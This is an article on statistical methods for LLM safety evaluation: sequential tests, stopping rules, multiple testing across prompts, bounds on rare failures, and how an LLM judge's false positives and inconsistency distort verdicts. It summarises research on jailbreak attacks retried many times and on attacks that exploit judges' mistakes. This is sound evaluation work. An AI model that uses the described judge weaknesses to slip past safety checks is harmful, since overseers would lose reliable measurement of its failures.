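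Pilditch tested the safeguard on synthetic data in which 0.65% of trials were successes. Without it, sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, sampling continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But in this test, the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard, so the run might still have stopped at 120 trials.

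### What the savings measure

The main validation covered three kinds of score at low, middling and high performance, for nine settings in total. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with ten answers to each of about 200 prompts. Pilditch ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped.

| Type of score | Planned trials removed | Average change in the score (0 to 1 scale) |
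|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59% to 84% | 0.006 |
| Rubric, 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 0.011 |

These savings depend heavily on the original plan. Pilditch also took ordinary averages over the same numbers of trials in 100 random orders. These averages came within 0.017 of the full score for the pass/fail settings and within 0.003 for the continuous ones, so a smaller fixed sample would have done about as well. When nobody knows a suitable sample size beforehand, optstop has the advantage of finding one during the run.

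The score changes are small for a benchmark but can be large relative to a safety limit. Pilditch pooled the nine settings and concluded that early stopping had no meaningful effect, counting any difference within 2 points as negligible. If the acceptable failure rate is 2%, an error of 2 points could make a model at the limit look like one that never fails. The lowest success rate in any pass/fail setting was about 5%, so none of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, and they provide little evidence about models that fail once in several hundred answers.

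### A credible interval and a false alarm limit

A 97% credible interval has a 97% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior, the model and the data. Pilditch notes that this does not depend on why sampling stopped, because the stopping rule does not enter the calculation. A false alarm limit, however, applies to the whole procedure and has to hold at every acceptable rate, even those the prior made implausible.

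Credible intervals don't limit false alarms when an evaluator uses them to reach verdicts. Suppose the evaluator keeps sampling until the whole interval lies above a 5% limit. If the model's true rate is exactly 5%, the evaluator is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as with repeated significance tests, even though each interval correctly summarises the data under the prior. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough carries less risk, because the evaluator isn't waiting for a particular result, but it doesn't limit false alarms either.

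Pilditch also measured how often the intervals contained the true rate in simulations with a fixed number of prompts and ten answers to each. Intervals with a nominal 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and moderate differences between prompts. A simpler explanation may be that the interval estimates the average over the prompts tested, while the simulation compares it with the average over the population those prompts were drawn from. With these settings, the choice of prompts contributes as much variance as the answers do, so an interval that allows only for variance in the answers would contain the population average about 82% of the time. If this explanation is right, a narrow interval from optstop applies only to the prompts tested.

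### Precision and decision rules in one framework

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM Research framework with rules for stopping at a precise estimate or at a verdict. The framework checks the results after each batch and corrects for the repeated looks with Pocock's method, which comes from clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the maximum number of looks and uses the same stricter significance threshold at each one. With five looks at the 5% level, for example, a test statistic must reach 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96.

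They tried it on records from 206 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An evaluator who accepts a 95% interval of ±2.5 points, the same 5-point total width that Pilditch used, would need only 20% of the examples. An interval of ±2 points needs about 30%, and ±1.5 needs about half. Beyond that, more data does little to narrow the interval, partly because the overall score gives small datasets the same weight as large ones, and the small datasets' uncertainty dominates.

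Another experiment added a decision rule that discarded any model whose score was clearly below 60 and estimated the rest to within ±2 points. The rule removed 86 models early and cut the examples used from 50% of the total to 30%. A precision rule alone would have kept testing those models, even though nobody intended to use them. The 50% needed without the decision rule is higher than the 30% reported earlier for the same ±2 points. The earlier figures, including the 80% saving, may leave out the correction for repeated looks, which widens the intervals and so requires more examples.

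Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the 50 best. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed no more than 40% of the examples, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used them all without producing a result. Many of the close comparisons became much shorter when the evaluator could declare two models equivalent if they differed by less than 2 points. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) also warn that comparing close models may take almost the full set of examples.

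The framework would need care when failures are rare. Pocock's method assumes that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, but if a model fails 1% of the time, 37% of 100-answer batches contain no failures.

An evaluator who needs both a verdict and a score can run Wald's test until it gives a verdict, then keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough to publish. The extra answers do not affect the test's error rates as long as the evaluator does not revise the verdict. If the final estimate falls in the indifference zone, the report should give both the verdict and the estimate.

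### Choosing which prompt to sample next

A precision rule can save more if the evaluator also chooses the prompts that will narrow the interval fastest. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a preliminary paper, use earlier models' results to predict whether a new model will answer each benchmark question correctly. One of their methods turns each answer into an estimate of the average score:

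average prediction + (x − p̂) / (Nq),

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p̂ is the prediction for that question, N is the number of questions and q is the probability of choosing this one. If the evaluator chooses a question five times as often as under uniform sampling, each answer to it gets a fifth of the weight. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

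Hsu and Shekhar build a confidence sequence by betting on these estimates, and they stop sampling when the interval is narrow enough. Its coverage holds whenever sampling stops. Unlike optstop's credible interval, it can also support a verdict. If the interval lies wholly on one side of a limit, the chance that the verdict is wrong is at most α.

On synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions, no way of choosing questions was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive. This is partly because the other methods choose some questions rarely. An answer to a question chosen at a tenth of the uniform rate counts ten times as much, so the bets must be smaller to keep the wealth from going negative, and smaller bets narrow the interval more slowly.

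Longjohn and colleagues also choose prompts one at a time, but they use a fixed number of answers and have no stopping rule. They want to know how many prompts a model refuses more than 95% of the time. For each prompt, they calculate the probability γ that its refusal rate is at or below 95%. They measure the uncertainty in the count by summing γ(1 − γ) over all the prompts, and they next sample an answer to the prompt expected to reduce this sum most. With their prior, γ is still about 30% after the model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten, and about 2% after 50 out of 50.

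Adaptive methods, which choose the prompt to sample next, were compared with going through the prompts in rotation, with a budget of 50 answers per prompt. The adaptive methods reduced the uncertainty faster when the question was which of two models gave the better answer, but they gave no significant advantage on the JailbreakBench refusals. The model refused most of those prompts nearly every time, and confirming that each refusal rate was above 95% took many answers. The adaptive methods therefore distributed their answers over much the same prompts as the rotation did.

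## How do verdicts on single prompts add up to a verdict on a model?

A sequential test can examine the failure rate on one prompt, by sampling many answers to it, or across a population of prompts, by drawing a new prompt for each answer. The two kinds of test can give different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a uniform model has a 2% chance of answering unsafely each time it is given any prompt, while a patchy model always answers one prompt in fifty unsafely and never fails on the others. Both have an average failure rate of 2%. But if users try each prompt 100 times, the uniform model will give at least one unsafe answer to 87% of the prompts, and the patchy model to only 2%.

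If the evaluator draws a new prompt at random for every answer, each label has a 2% chance of being unsafe under either model, and the labels are independent. Wald's test then works as before, although the evaluator can't use it to distinguish a uniform model from a patchy one. If the evaluator reuses prompts, the test still works for uniform models but not for patchy ones. The table shows its error rates for patchy models when the acceptable rate is 2% and the unacceptable rate is 10%.

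| Prompts used | False alarms at an average rate of 2% | Missed failures at an average rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt for every answer | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Ten random prompts in rotation | 18% | 35% |
| One random prompt, repeated | 2% | 90% |

With ten prompts, the verdict depends on whether the sample includes a prompt on which the model fails. A patchy model that fails on one prompt in ten has a 35% chance of getting ten prompts on which it doesn't fail, and it then passes after 35 safe answers. That verdict is correct only for the sampled prompts, not for the population they came from.

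### Why repeated answers add so little

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. With n prompts and T answers to each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between the prompts' failure rates and σ_w² is the average variance of the answers to a single prompt. Extra answers per prompt reduce only the part with σ_w². In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even unlimited answers to each question reduce the variance by no more than two thirds. Tripling the number of questions, with one answer to each, would do the same.

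Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that lies between questions. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a benchmark for finding and combining facts. At a correlation of 0.5, 40 answers to each of ten prompts carry about as much information about the average as one answer to each of 20 prompts. Both are capability benchmarks, so the share may be quite different for unsafe answers.

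Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for a budget of 400 answers, 100 tasks with four answers each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 answers each. They assume an intraclass correlation of about 0.83, which is above the range they measured, but the reduction would still be 65% at a correlation of 0.5. However, their formula for a confidence interval treats all answers as independent, a mistake Miller warns against.

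When the sample size is fixed, the usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group of related answers. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated answers similarly, by resampling whole groups instead of single answers. Neither method helps much when there are only a few prompts, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard intervals for clustered questions fail in small samples.

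In a sequential test, the evaluator can avoid the problem by counting each prompt as one observation. Suppose the evaluator draws prompts at random and grades five answers to each. The share of unsafe answers to a prompt is then a score between 0 and 1, so the betting tests for harm scores apply directly. Grading five answers makes each score less noisy, but each prompt still adds only one observation to the test.

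### How much real prompts differ

Real models fall somewhere between perfectly uniform and perfectly patchy. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to trick them. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers drawn at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
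|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of the requests that Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered harmfully must have low failure rates, since so few got a harmful answer under greedy decoding. With so many draws, the judge's mistakes could matter too. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that this judge wrongly flags safe answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

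The ranking of models can depend on the number of attempts per request. Angell and colleagues report that the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more once they drew over 1,000 answers per request. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a verdict on one wording is weak evidence about another.

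### Two hundred tests at once

A developer may want not only a low average failure rate but also an acceptable rate on each of, say, 200 important prompts. If the evaluator runs Wald's test on each prompt with α at 5%, and all 200 have acceptable failure rates, the evaluator should expect up to about ten false alarms. In the example with rates of 2% and 10%, the actual false alarm rate is 3.0%, so the expected number is six, but the chance of at least one is 99.8%. A rule that rejects the model after any unsafe verdict would therefore reject almost every model whose prompts are all at the acceptable limit.

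The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, so running 200 tests at 0.025% each keeps that chance within 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Wald's upper boundary rises from 2.94 to ln(0.95/0.00025), or about 8.24. Each unsafe answer adds 1.609 to the running sum, so an unsafe verdict takes six unsafe answers in a row instead of two.

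The correction hardly moves the lower boundary, so an unbroken run of safe answers ends the test after 36 answers instead of 35. By Wald's rough formulas, the average number of answers needed rises from 52 to 58 for a prompt that gets unsafe answers 2% of the time, and from 31 to 91 for one that gets them 10% of the time.

A model is acceptable if no prompt fails more than 2% of the time, and unacceptable if any prompt fails at least 10% of the time. If the model passes only when every prompt passes, missed failures need no correction for the number of prompts. A model with one prompt that fails 10% of the time can pass only if the test misses that prompt, which happens at most about 5% of the time, however many other prompts there are. With the Bonferroni correction for false alarms, both errors in the verdict on the whole model are limited to about 5%. But even if nothing fails, a safe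 verdict takes 7,200 answers, compared with 35 for a test of the average rate.

### Sharing evidence between prompts

Bonferroni wastes evidence when many prompts are somewhat bad, because it requires overwhelming evidence from a single prompt. Simes's test sorts the prompts' p-values, where a p-value is the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the prompt is acceptable. It rejects the hypothesis that all 200 prompts are acceptable if the smallest p-value is at most 0.00025, or the second smallest is at most 0.0005, or the tenth smallest is at most 0.0025, and so on for the rest. Ten prompts with p-values of 0.0025 are therefore enough to reject the hypothesis, even though Bonferroni would require one prompt with a p-value of at most 0.00025.

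Simes's test shows only that at least one prompt is unacceptable. To identify which, the evaluator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200 and flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are acceptable, at 5%. A list of 40 flagged prompts might then include two acceptable ones, which is tolerable if developers use the list to decide what to fix. The procedure is less suitable if one flagged prompt is enough to block a release. *evalci* offers this procedure and Holm's, a less conservative version of Bonferroni, for comparisons between models, and applies them to every comparison rather than only those a user might want to report.

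Simes's test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure need p-values that remain valid however the evaluator decided to stop. They also need the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways. Tests that share a model, a judge and a server may not meet that condition.

E-values, the values of e-processes when testing stops, avoid both difficulties. If a prompt is acceptable, its likelihood ratio has an expected value of at most 1. If all 200 prompts are acceptable, the average of their ratios therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, even if the ratios depend on each other. The evaluator can reject the hypothesis that all the prompts are acceptable when the average reaches 20, which requires the ratios to total 4,000. That total can come from one prompt with a ratio of 4,000 or from ten prompts with ratios of 400 each.

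An e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags k prompts if each has an e-value of at least 200/(0.05k). If the model gives four unsafe answers in a row to each of ten prompts, each prompt has a likelihood ratio of 5⁴, or 625. This is above the threshold of 400 for ten prompts, so the procedure flags all ten, while Bonferroni would flag none. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate within 5% under any dependence between the e-values.

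E-values give weaker evidence than ordinary p-values when the sample is fixed. If an evaluator plans exactly 100 answers to a prompt and ten are unsafe, the p-value against a 2% failure rate is 0.00003. The likelihood ratio, used as an e-value, is about 4,600, and its reciprocal gives a larger p-value of 0.0002. An evaluator should therefore use ordinary p-values if the plan is fixed and the prompts are independent, and e-values if they stop early or move effort between prompts as results arrive.

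### Failures too rare to wait for

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 answers without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which would take 3,688. Wald's sequential test of a 0.01% failure rate against 0.1% takes 3,270 answers even if none of them fail. No stopping rule can clear a model after fewer than 2,995 clean answers and still keep the chance of clearing one that fails 0.1% of the time to 5%.

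Early stopping mainly reduces the number of answers needed to test bad models. With these rates, Wald's test gives an unsafe verdict if two failures occur within about 1,800 answers. A model that fails 1% of the time reaches that verdict after about 200 answers on average. Wald's test can also still give a safe verdict after an occasional failure. A plan that requires 2,995 answers without a failure would reject a model with a 0.01% failure rate about 26% of the time, and a fixed-size plan that limits both error rates to 5% would need about 6,300 answers.

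Testing 200 prompts separately at these rates would take about 654,000 answers, even without a correction for multiple testing. These would cost only about $55 at the prices Broadwater paid for short answers from small models. At Bhardwaj's figure of $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, testing a single scenario would cost at least $16,000.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by shifting its internal activations towards harmful replies. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. This makes the estimate right on average, provided the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. They can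 estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through an interface.

Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates like these have no guarantee of accuracy. Their method searches the tree of possible answers, finds branches that the judge labels harmful, and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on the flag rate, because any harmful branches the search missed would only raise it. For one request about making a bomb, the search gave a lower bound of 0.00006% with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, which showed only that the rate was probably below 4.9%.

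A lower bound can show that a model fails too often, but it can't show that the model is safe. These bounds are far below any limit discussed so far. The judge in that experiment also counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names, so some of the measured probability may come from harmless answers.

### How long until the first failure?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict when the first unsafe answer will come for a prompt that may need thousands of answers. They define the time to an unsafe sample, T, as the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. They aim to set a lower bound L for each prompt so that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts.

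Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict T from the prompt, then correct its predictions using a separate set of calibration prompts. They choose at random which of these to sample, and draw answers to each selected prompt up to a limit based on the prediction. Prompts with a lower chance of selection get more weight. They then choose the highest bounds that appear to be wrong for no more than 10% of prompts. After calibration, a new prompt needs a prediction but no sampling.

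The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested on the small model Llama 3.2 1B with 99,442 sentence openings, and larger budgets gave higher bounds. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker, at about 87% with 95% confidence, given about 20,000 calibration prompts and the most favourable weights. Unlike Wald's test, the method allows successive answers to the same prompt to depend on one another.

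The 90% is an average over prompts, so it can hide prompts that are consistently unsafe. If 5% of prompts always drew an unsafe answer, an evaluator could promise 1,000 safe answers for every prompt and be right for 95% of them. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within a group of prompts chosen because their bounds are high or low. The guarantee also requires that the prompts be drawn independently from one distribution and that the sampling limit for each prompt not depend on its answers. An evaluator therefore can't raise the limit for a prompt because its early answers look suspicious.

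### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Attackers can retry a request until it works, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of harmful requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts. Estimating each request's success rate from a small number of attempts and extrapolating gives results that are too low, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero and is therefore predicted never to succeed.

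Feng and colleagues assume instead that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, then for large n and N

1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a.

The parameter a describes how many requests have success rates close to zero. If 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the share that has not yet succeeded falls from 20% to 10% by 1,000 attempts. With a smaller a, more of the remaining requests keep failing for a long time.

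They tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Forecasts of the success rate within 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious approach. However, the forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error here. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

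The beta assumption also implies that every request will eventually succeed. A hundred attempts can't distinguish a request that succeeds once in 100,000 tries from one that never does, so forecasts depend more on the assumption the further they go beyond the number of attempts tested. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted values describe one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

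*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates to new prompts as well as new attempts. It takes the ten evaluation prompts most likely to draw the unwanted behaviour, fits a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale, and extends the line to estimate how likely the behaviour is on the worst of the many prompts that users will send. Because the forecast is based on ten prompts, it is sensitive to which prompts the evaluation included.

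### When does a verdict extend to untested prompts?

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when a limited number of tests can justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. If the claim is about an average over a stated distribution of prompts, random draws from that distribution are enough, and the evaluator needs no assumptions about how the model works. Wald's test is therefore valid for both uniform and patchy models when every answer comes from a new random prompt.

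The prompts have to be drawn from the distribution that the claim is about. An evaluator who wants separate averages for m settings, such as different languages, may need m times as many answers if the settings have no prompts in common. If the settings overlap, the evaluator can draw prompts from a mixture of them and weight each answer by how much more common its prompt is in a given setting than in the mixture. Wu and colleagues show that the number of answers needed then depends on the degree of overlap and on the logarithm of m. The Bonferroni boundary also grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so 200 tests raise it by ln 200.

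Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the choice of prompt distribution can matter. They generate random prompts from a second language model's vocabulary and estimate how often the tested model's output becomes extremely long or repetitive. To reach rare cases, the method keeps the prompts with the most extreme outputs, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, because a safe/unsafe label does not show which safe answers came closest to failing.

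Claims about the worst case are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues compare a program that never fails with one that fails on a single block of consecutive inputs at a random position. A 40-bit input can take about 1.1 trillion values. If 1,001 of them fail, a million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting one, so the evaluator will almost always see the same results from both programs. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is a pass until a test hits the block. The failing program can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

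Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of limited size, and they expect but do not prove a similar result for neural networks. A few tests may still be enough to support a worst-case claim if we know something about the model that links its behaviour on tested and untested inputs. Nobody has established such a link for the safety of language models in general.

An attacker looks for prompts that make the model fail, however rare they are in ordinary use. The program with 1,001 bad inputs has an average failure rate of about one in a billion, so a safe verdict on that rate would be correct, but an attacker who found the block of bad inputs could make it fail every time. Evaluators can test a particular automated attack by treating its prompts as the distribution, as Feng and colleagues do. The verdict then covers new attempts by the same attack on the same kind of request, but not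 attacks invented later.

An evaluator can still conclude that a model is unsafe from prompts chosen by an attacker, because the bet against p ≤ 2% remains valid when prompts are picked based on earlier answers. If the bet never reaches its threshold, the evaluator learns only that this search did not find enough failures.

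## What do a judge's mistakes do to the error rates?

The worked examples so far have mostly treated the judge's labels as correct. Because the test's only data are the judge's flags, it can control errors only in conclusions about the flag rate q. To turn a conclusion about q into a verdict on the failure rate p, the evaluator also needs the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe answers it flags.

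### From failure rate to flag rate

A fresh answer is unsafe with probability p, and the judge then flags it with probability TPR. It is safe with probability 1 − p, and the judge then flags it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. A model that fails 2% of the time then has a flag rate of 4.74%, and a model that fails 10% of the time has a flag rate of 11.7%. If the evaluator ignores the judge's mistakes and runs Wald's test with rates of 2% and 10% and 5% error limits, exact calculation gives these results:

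| True failure rate | Flag rate | Unsafe verdicts with a perfect judge | Unsafe verdicts with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 11% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 3% | 40% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 95% | 98% |

The false alarm rate rises from 3% to about 40%. (Wald's rough formula, which ignores overshoot, gives a rise from 5% to 45%.) Even a model that never fails gets an unsafe verdict in one run out of nine. A judge that misses unsafe answers has the opposite effect. If it never flags a safe answer but misses half of the unsafe ones, it flags 5% of the answers from a model that fails 10% of the time, and the test calls that model safe in 54% of runs.

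An evaluator who knows TPR and FPR can correct for the judge's mistakes by running the same test on the flag rates, 4.74% against 11.7%. A flagged answer now adds ln(0.117/0.0474) = 0.904 to the sum, an unflagged one subtracts 0.076, and the boundaries don't change. Wald's guarantee holds again because the labels are independent draws with a known rate under each hypothesis. By the rough formulas, however, the average test lengthens from 52 answers to 90 for a model at the acceptable rate, and from 31 to 68 for one at the unacceptable rate.

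A judge's mistakes increase the number of answers needed far more when failures are rare. With an acceptable failure rate of 0.01% and an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, the judge flags 3.009% and 3.087% of answers. Nearly all of those flags are wrong, and the test has to detect a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. This takes about 255,000 answers on average at either rate. With a perfect judge, it would take about 4,000 at the acceptable rate and 1,900 at the unacceptable one. The false positive rate matters much more than the true positive rate when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, the average at the acceptable rate would drop to about 5,400.

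The judge's labels alone are not enough to estimate TPR and FPR. A flag rate of 4.74% could arise if the model fails 2% of the time and is scored by this judge, if it fails 4.74% of the time and the judge is perfect, or if it never fails and the judge wrongly flags 4.74% of safe answers. Judging more answers gives a more precise flag rate but doesn't show which explanation is right. That requires knowing which answers are really unsafe, so people usually label some of them.

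### Random flips and systematic mistakes

A judge with a 3% false positive rate might have a 3% chance of flagging any safe answer each time it reads one, so a second reading would usually clear a wrongly flagged answer. It might instead flag the same 3% of safe answers on every reading, for example because they quote the harmful request before refusing it.

If the evaluator draws a new random prompt for every answer, Wald's test works the same whether the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on a few, because the flag rate is the same. The distinction matters a great deal when the evaluator tests each prompt separately. Suppose the judge flags every safe answer to six of 200 prompts as unsafe, but no safe answers to the others. Its average false positive rate is 3%, but those six prompts will always get an unsafe verdict, even if the evaluator corrects for the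 average rate.

Running the judge again on the same answer shows how much of its error is random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose the better of two good answers to 29 questions, comparing each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the votes on a question went against that judge's own majority. A single vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, and it took the majority of 11 votes to match it 95% of the time.

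The average chance of a minority vote was 13.6%, but the questions fell into two groups. On 14 of them, the judges were nearly unanimous, and three votes were enough to match the majority 95% of the time. On the other 15 questions, even 15 votes matched the majority only 90% of the time, and 50 did not reach 95%. If every question had the average chance of a minority vote, three votes would be enough for all of them. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order, so some of the flips probably reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The figure of 11 votes is therefore a poor guide to how many a safety judge would need to label one answer safe or unsafe.

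Setting the temperature to zero reduces the flips but doesn't remove them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used one fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, at temperature zero, and had it compare the same two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts. The judge was unanimous on 40 prompts, and on the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. In a larger experiment, with ten models' answers to 500 prompts, the same judge's disagreement rate was 4.9%. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%.

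Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree, while Yagubyan counts votes against the majority, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. A judge that votes against its majority 13.6% of the time on a question would disagree with itself in 23.5% of pairs. Ayyagari also notes that the cloud service may have returned some stored responses, which would make the judges look more consistent than they are.

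Despite these flips, the same model won overall in all ten runs of Ayyagari's small experiment, because random flips largely average out over many prompts. In a safety test they don't fully cancel, because safe answers usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so there are more chances to flip a safe label than an unsafe one. The flag rate still settles to a stable value over many prompts, and the evaluator can correct for it.

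### What more votes can fix

Suppose the running example's judge makes only random mistakes, independently on each reading. Taking the majority of three votes then flags 0.26% of safe answers instead of 3%, and 97.2% of unsafe answers instead of 90%. The corrected Wald's test needs about 56 answers instead of 90 at the acceptable rate, and 35 instead of 68 at the unacceptable rate. But each answer now takes three judge calls, so the total at the acceptable rate rises from 90 calls to about 168. Voting is therefore worthwhile if answers cost much more than labels, as they do for long agent runs.

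If the judge's mistakes are systematic, all three votes agree, so taking the majority doesn't help. The test still needs 90 and 68 answers, and each must be judged three times. Repeat-judging studies can't detect this problem because they compare the judge with itself. For example, if a judge flagged every answer, a single vote would always match its majority vote.

Lowering a judge's temperature can replace random mistakes with mistakes that depend on the prompt's wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, gave judges the same pairs of answers under 48 differently worded prompts. When they lowered the temperature of one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with identical input disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the paper's measure of how much the verdicts depended on wording rose almost fivefold. At temperature 0, the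 wording decided close cases that could have gone either way at temperature 1, so repeating a call could no longer show that a case was close.

A safety judge's verdicts can also change with the wording of its policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the safety policy that a judge applies to records of agents' actions, and three annotators checked that the meaning had not changed. At temperature zero, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that came from rerunning the judge. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four main judges. Between 18% and 43% of the flipped verdicts were on cases that human annotators had found clear.

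Verdicts that flip in opposite directions partly cancel, so the flag rate may move by less than 9.1 points. But a net change of three points would be as large as the false positive rate in the running example. TPR and FPR therefore describe a judge with a particular prompt, and an evaluator who edits the prompt has to measure them again.

Other systematic errors depend on the model under test. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that LLM judges tend to grade models from their own family higher and can prefer longer answers. It proposes a statistical model that estimates these effects together with the tested models' performance.

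Extra votes on one answer can help show whether that answer was safe, but they give no information about the answers the model might give next. Counting them as separate observations therefore makes a sequential test stop too early. Suppose a perfect judge reads every answer five times, and the evaluator enters all five labels into Wald's test for rates of 2% and 10%. Seven safe answers then provide the 35 safe labels needed for a safe verdict, and a single unsafe answer before that produces an unsafe verdict. A model at the acceptable 2% rate gets a false alarm in 13% of runs, and a model that fails 10% of the time passes in 48%.

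### When the judge's error rates move

Evaluators usually check a judge against human labels before they use it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, examined whether the results of such a check carry over to answers produced by attacks. It used 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, four open models and five ways of making the requests. These included asking directly, adding strings of characters found by optimisation, having another model rewrite the request, and trying up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of it.

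The judge StrongREJECT screened all the answers, and people then rated only those it had flagged, on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if its instructions would not have worked. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts fit its report that the lowest rating was the most common.

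Four other judges then labelled a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers. On average they were little more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. According to the audit, part of the reported success of many attacks comes from harmless answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful. An attack that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever the judge flags selects partly for the judge's mistakes.

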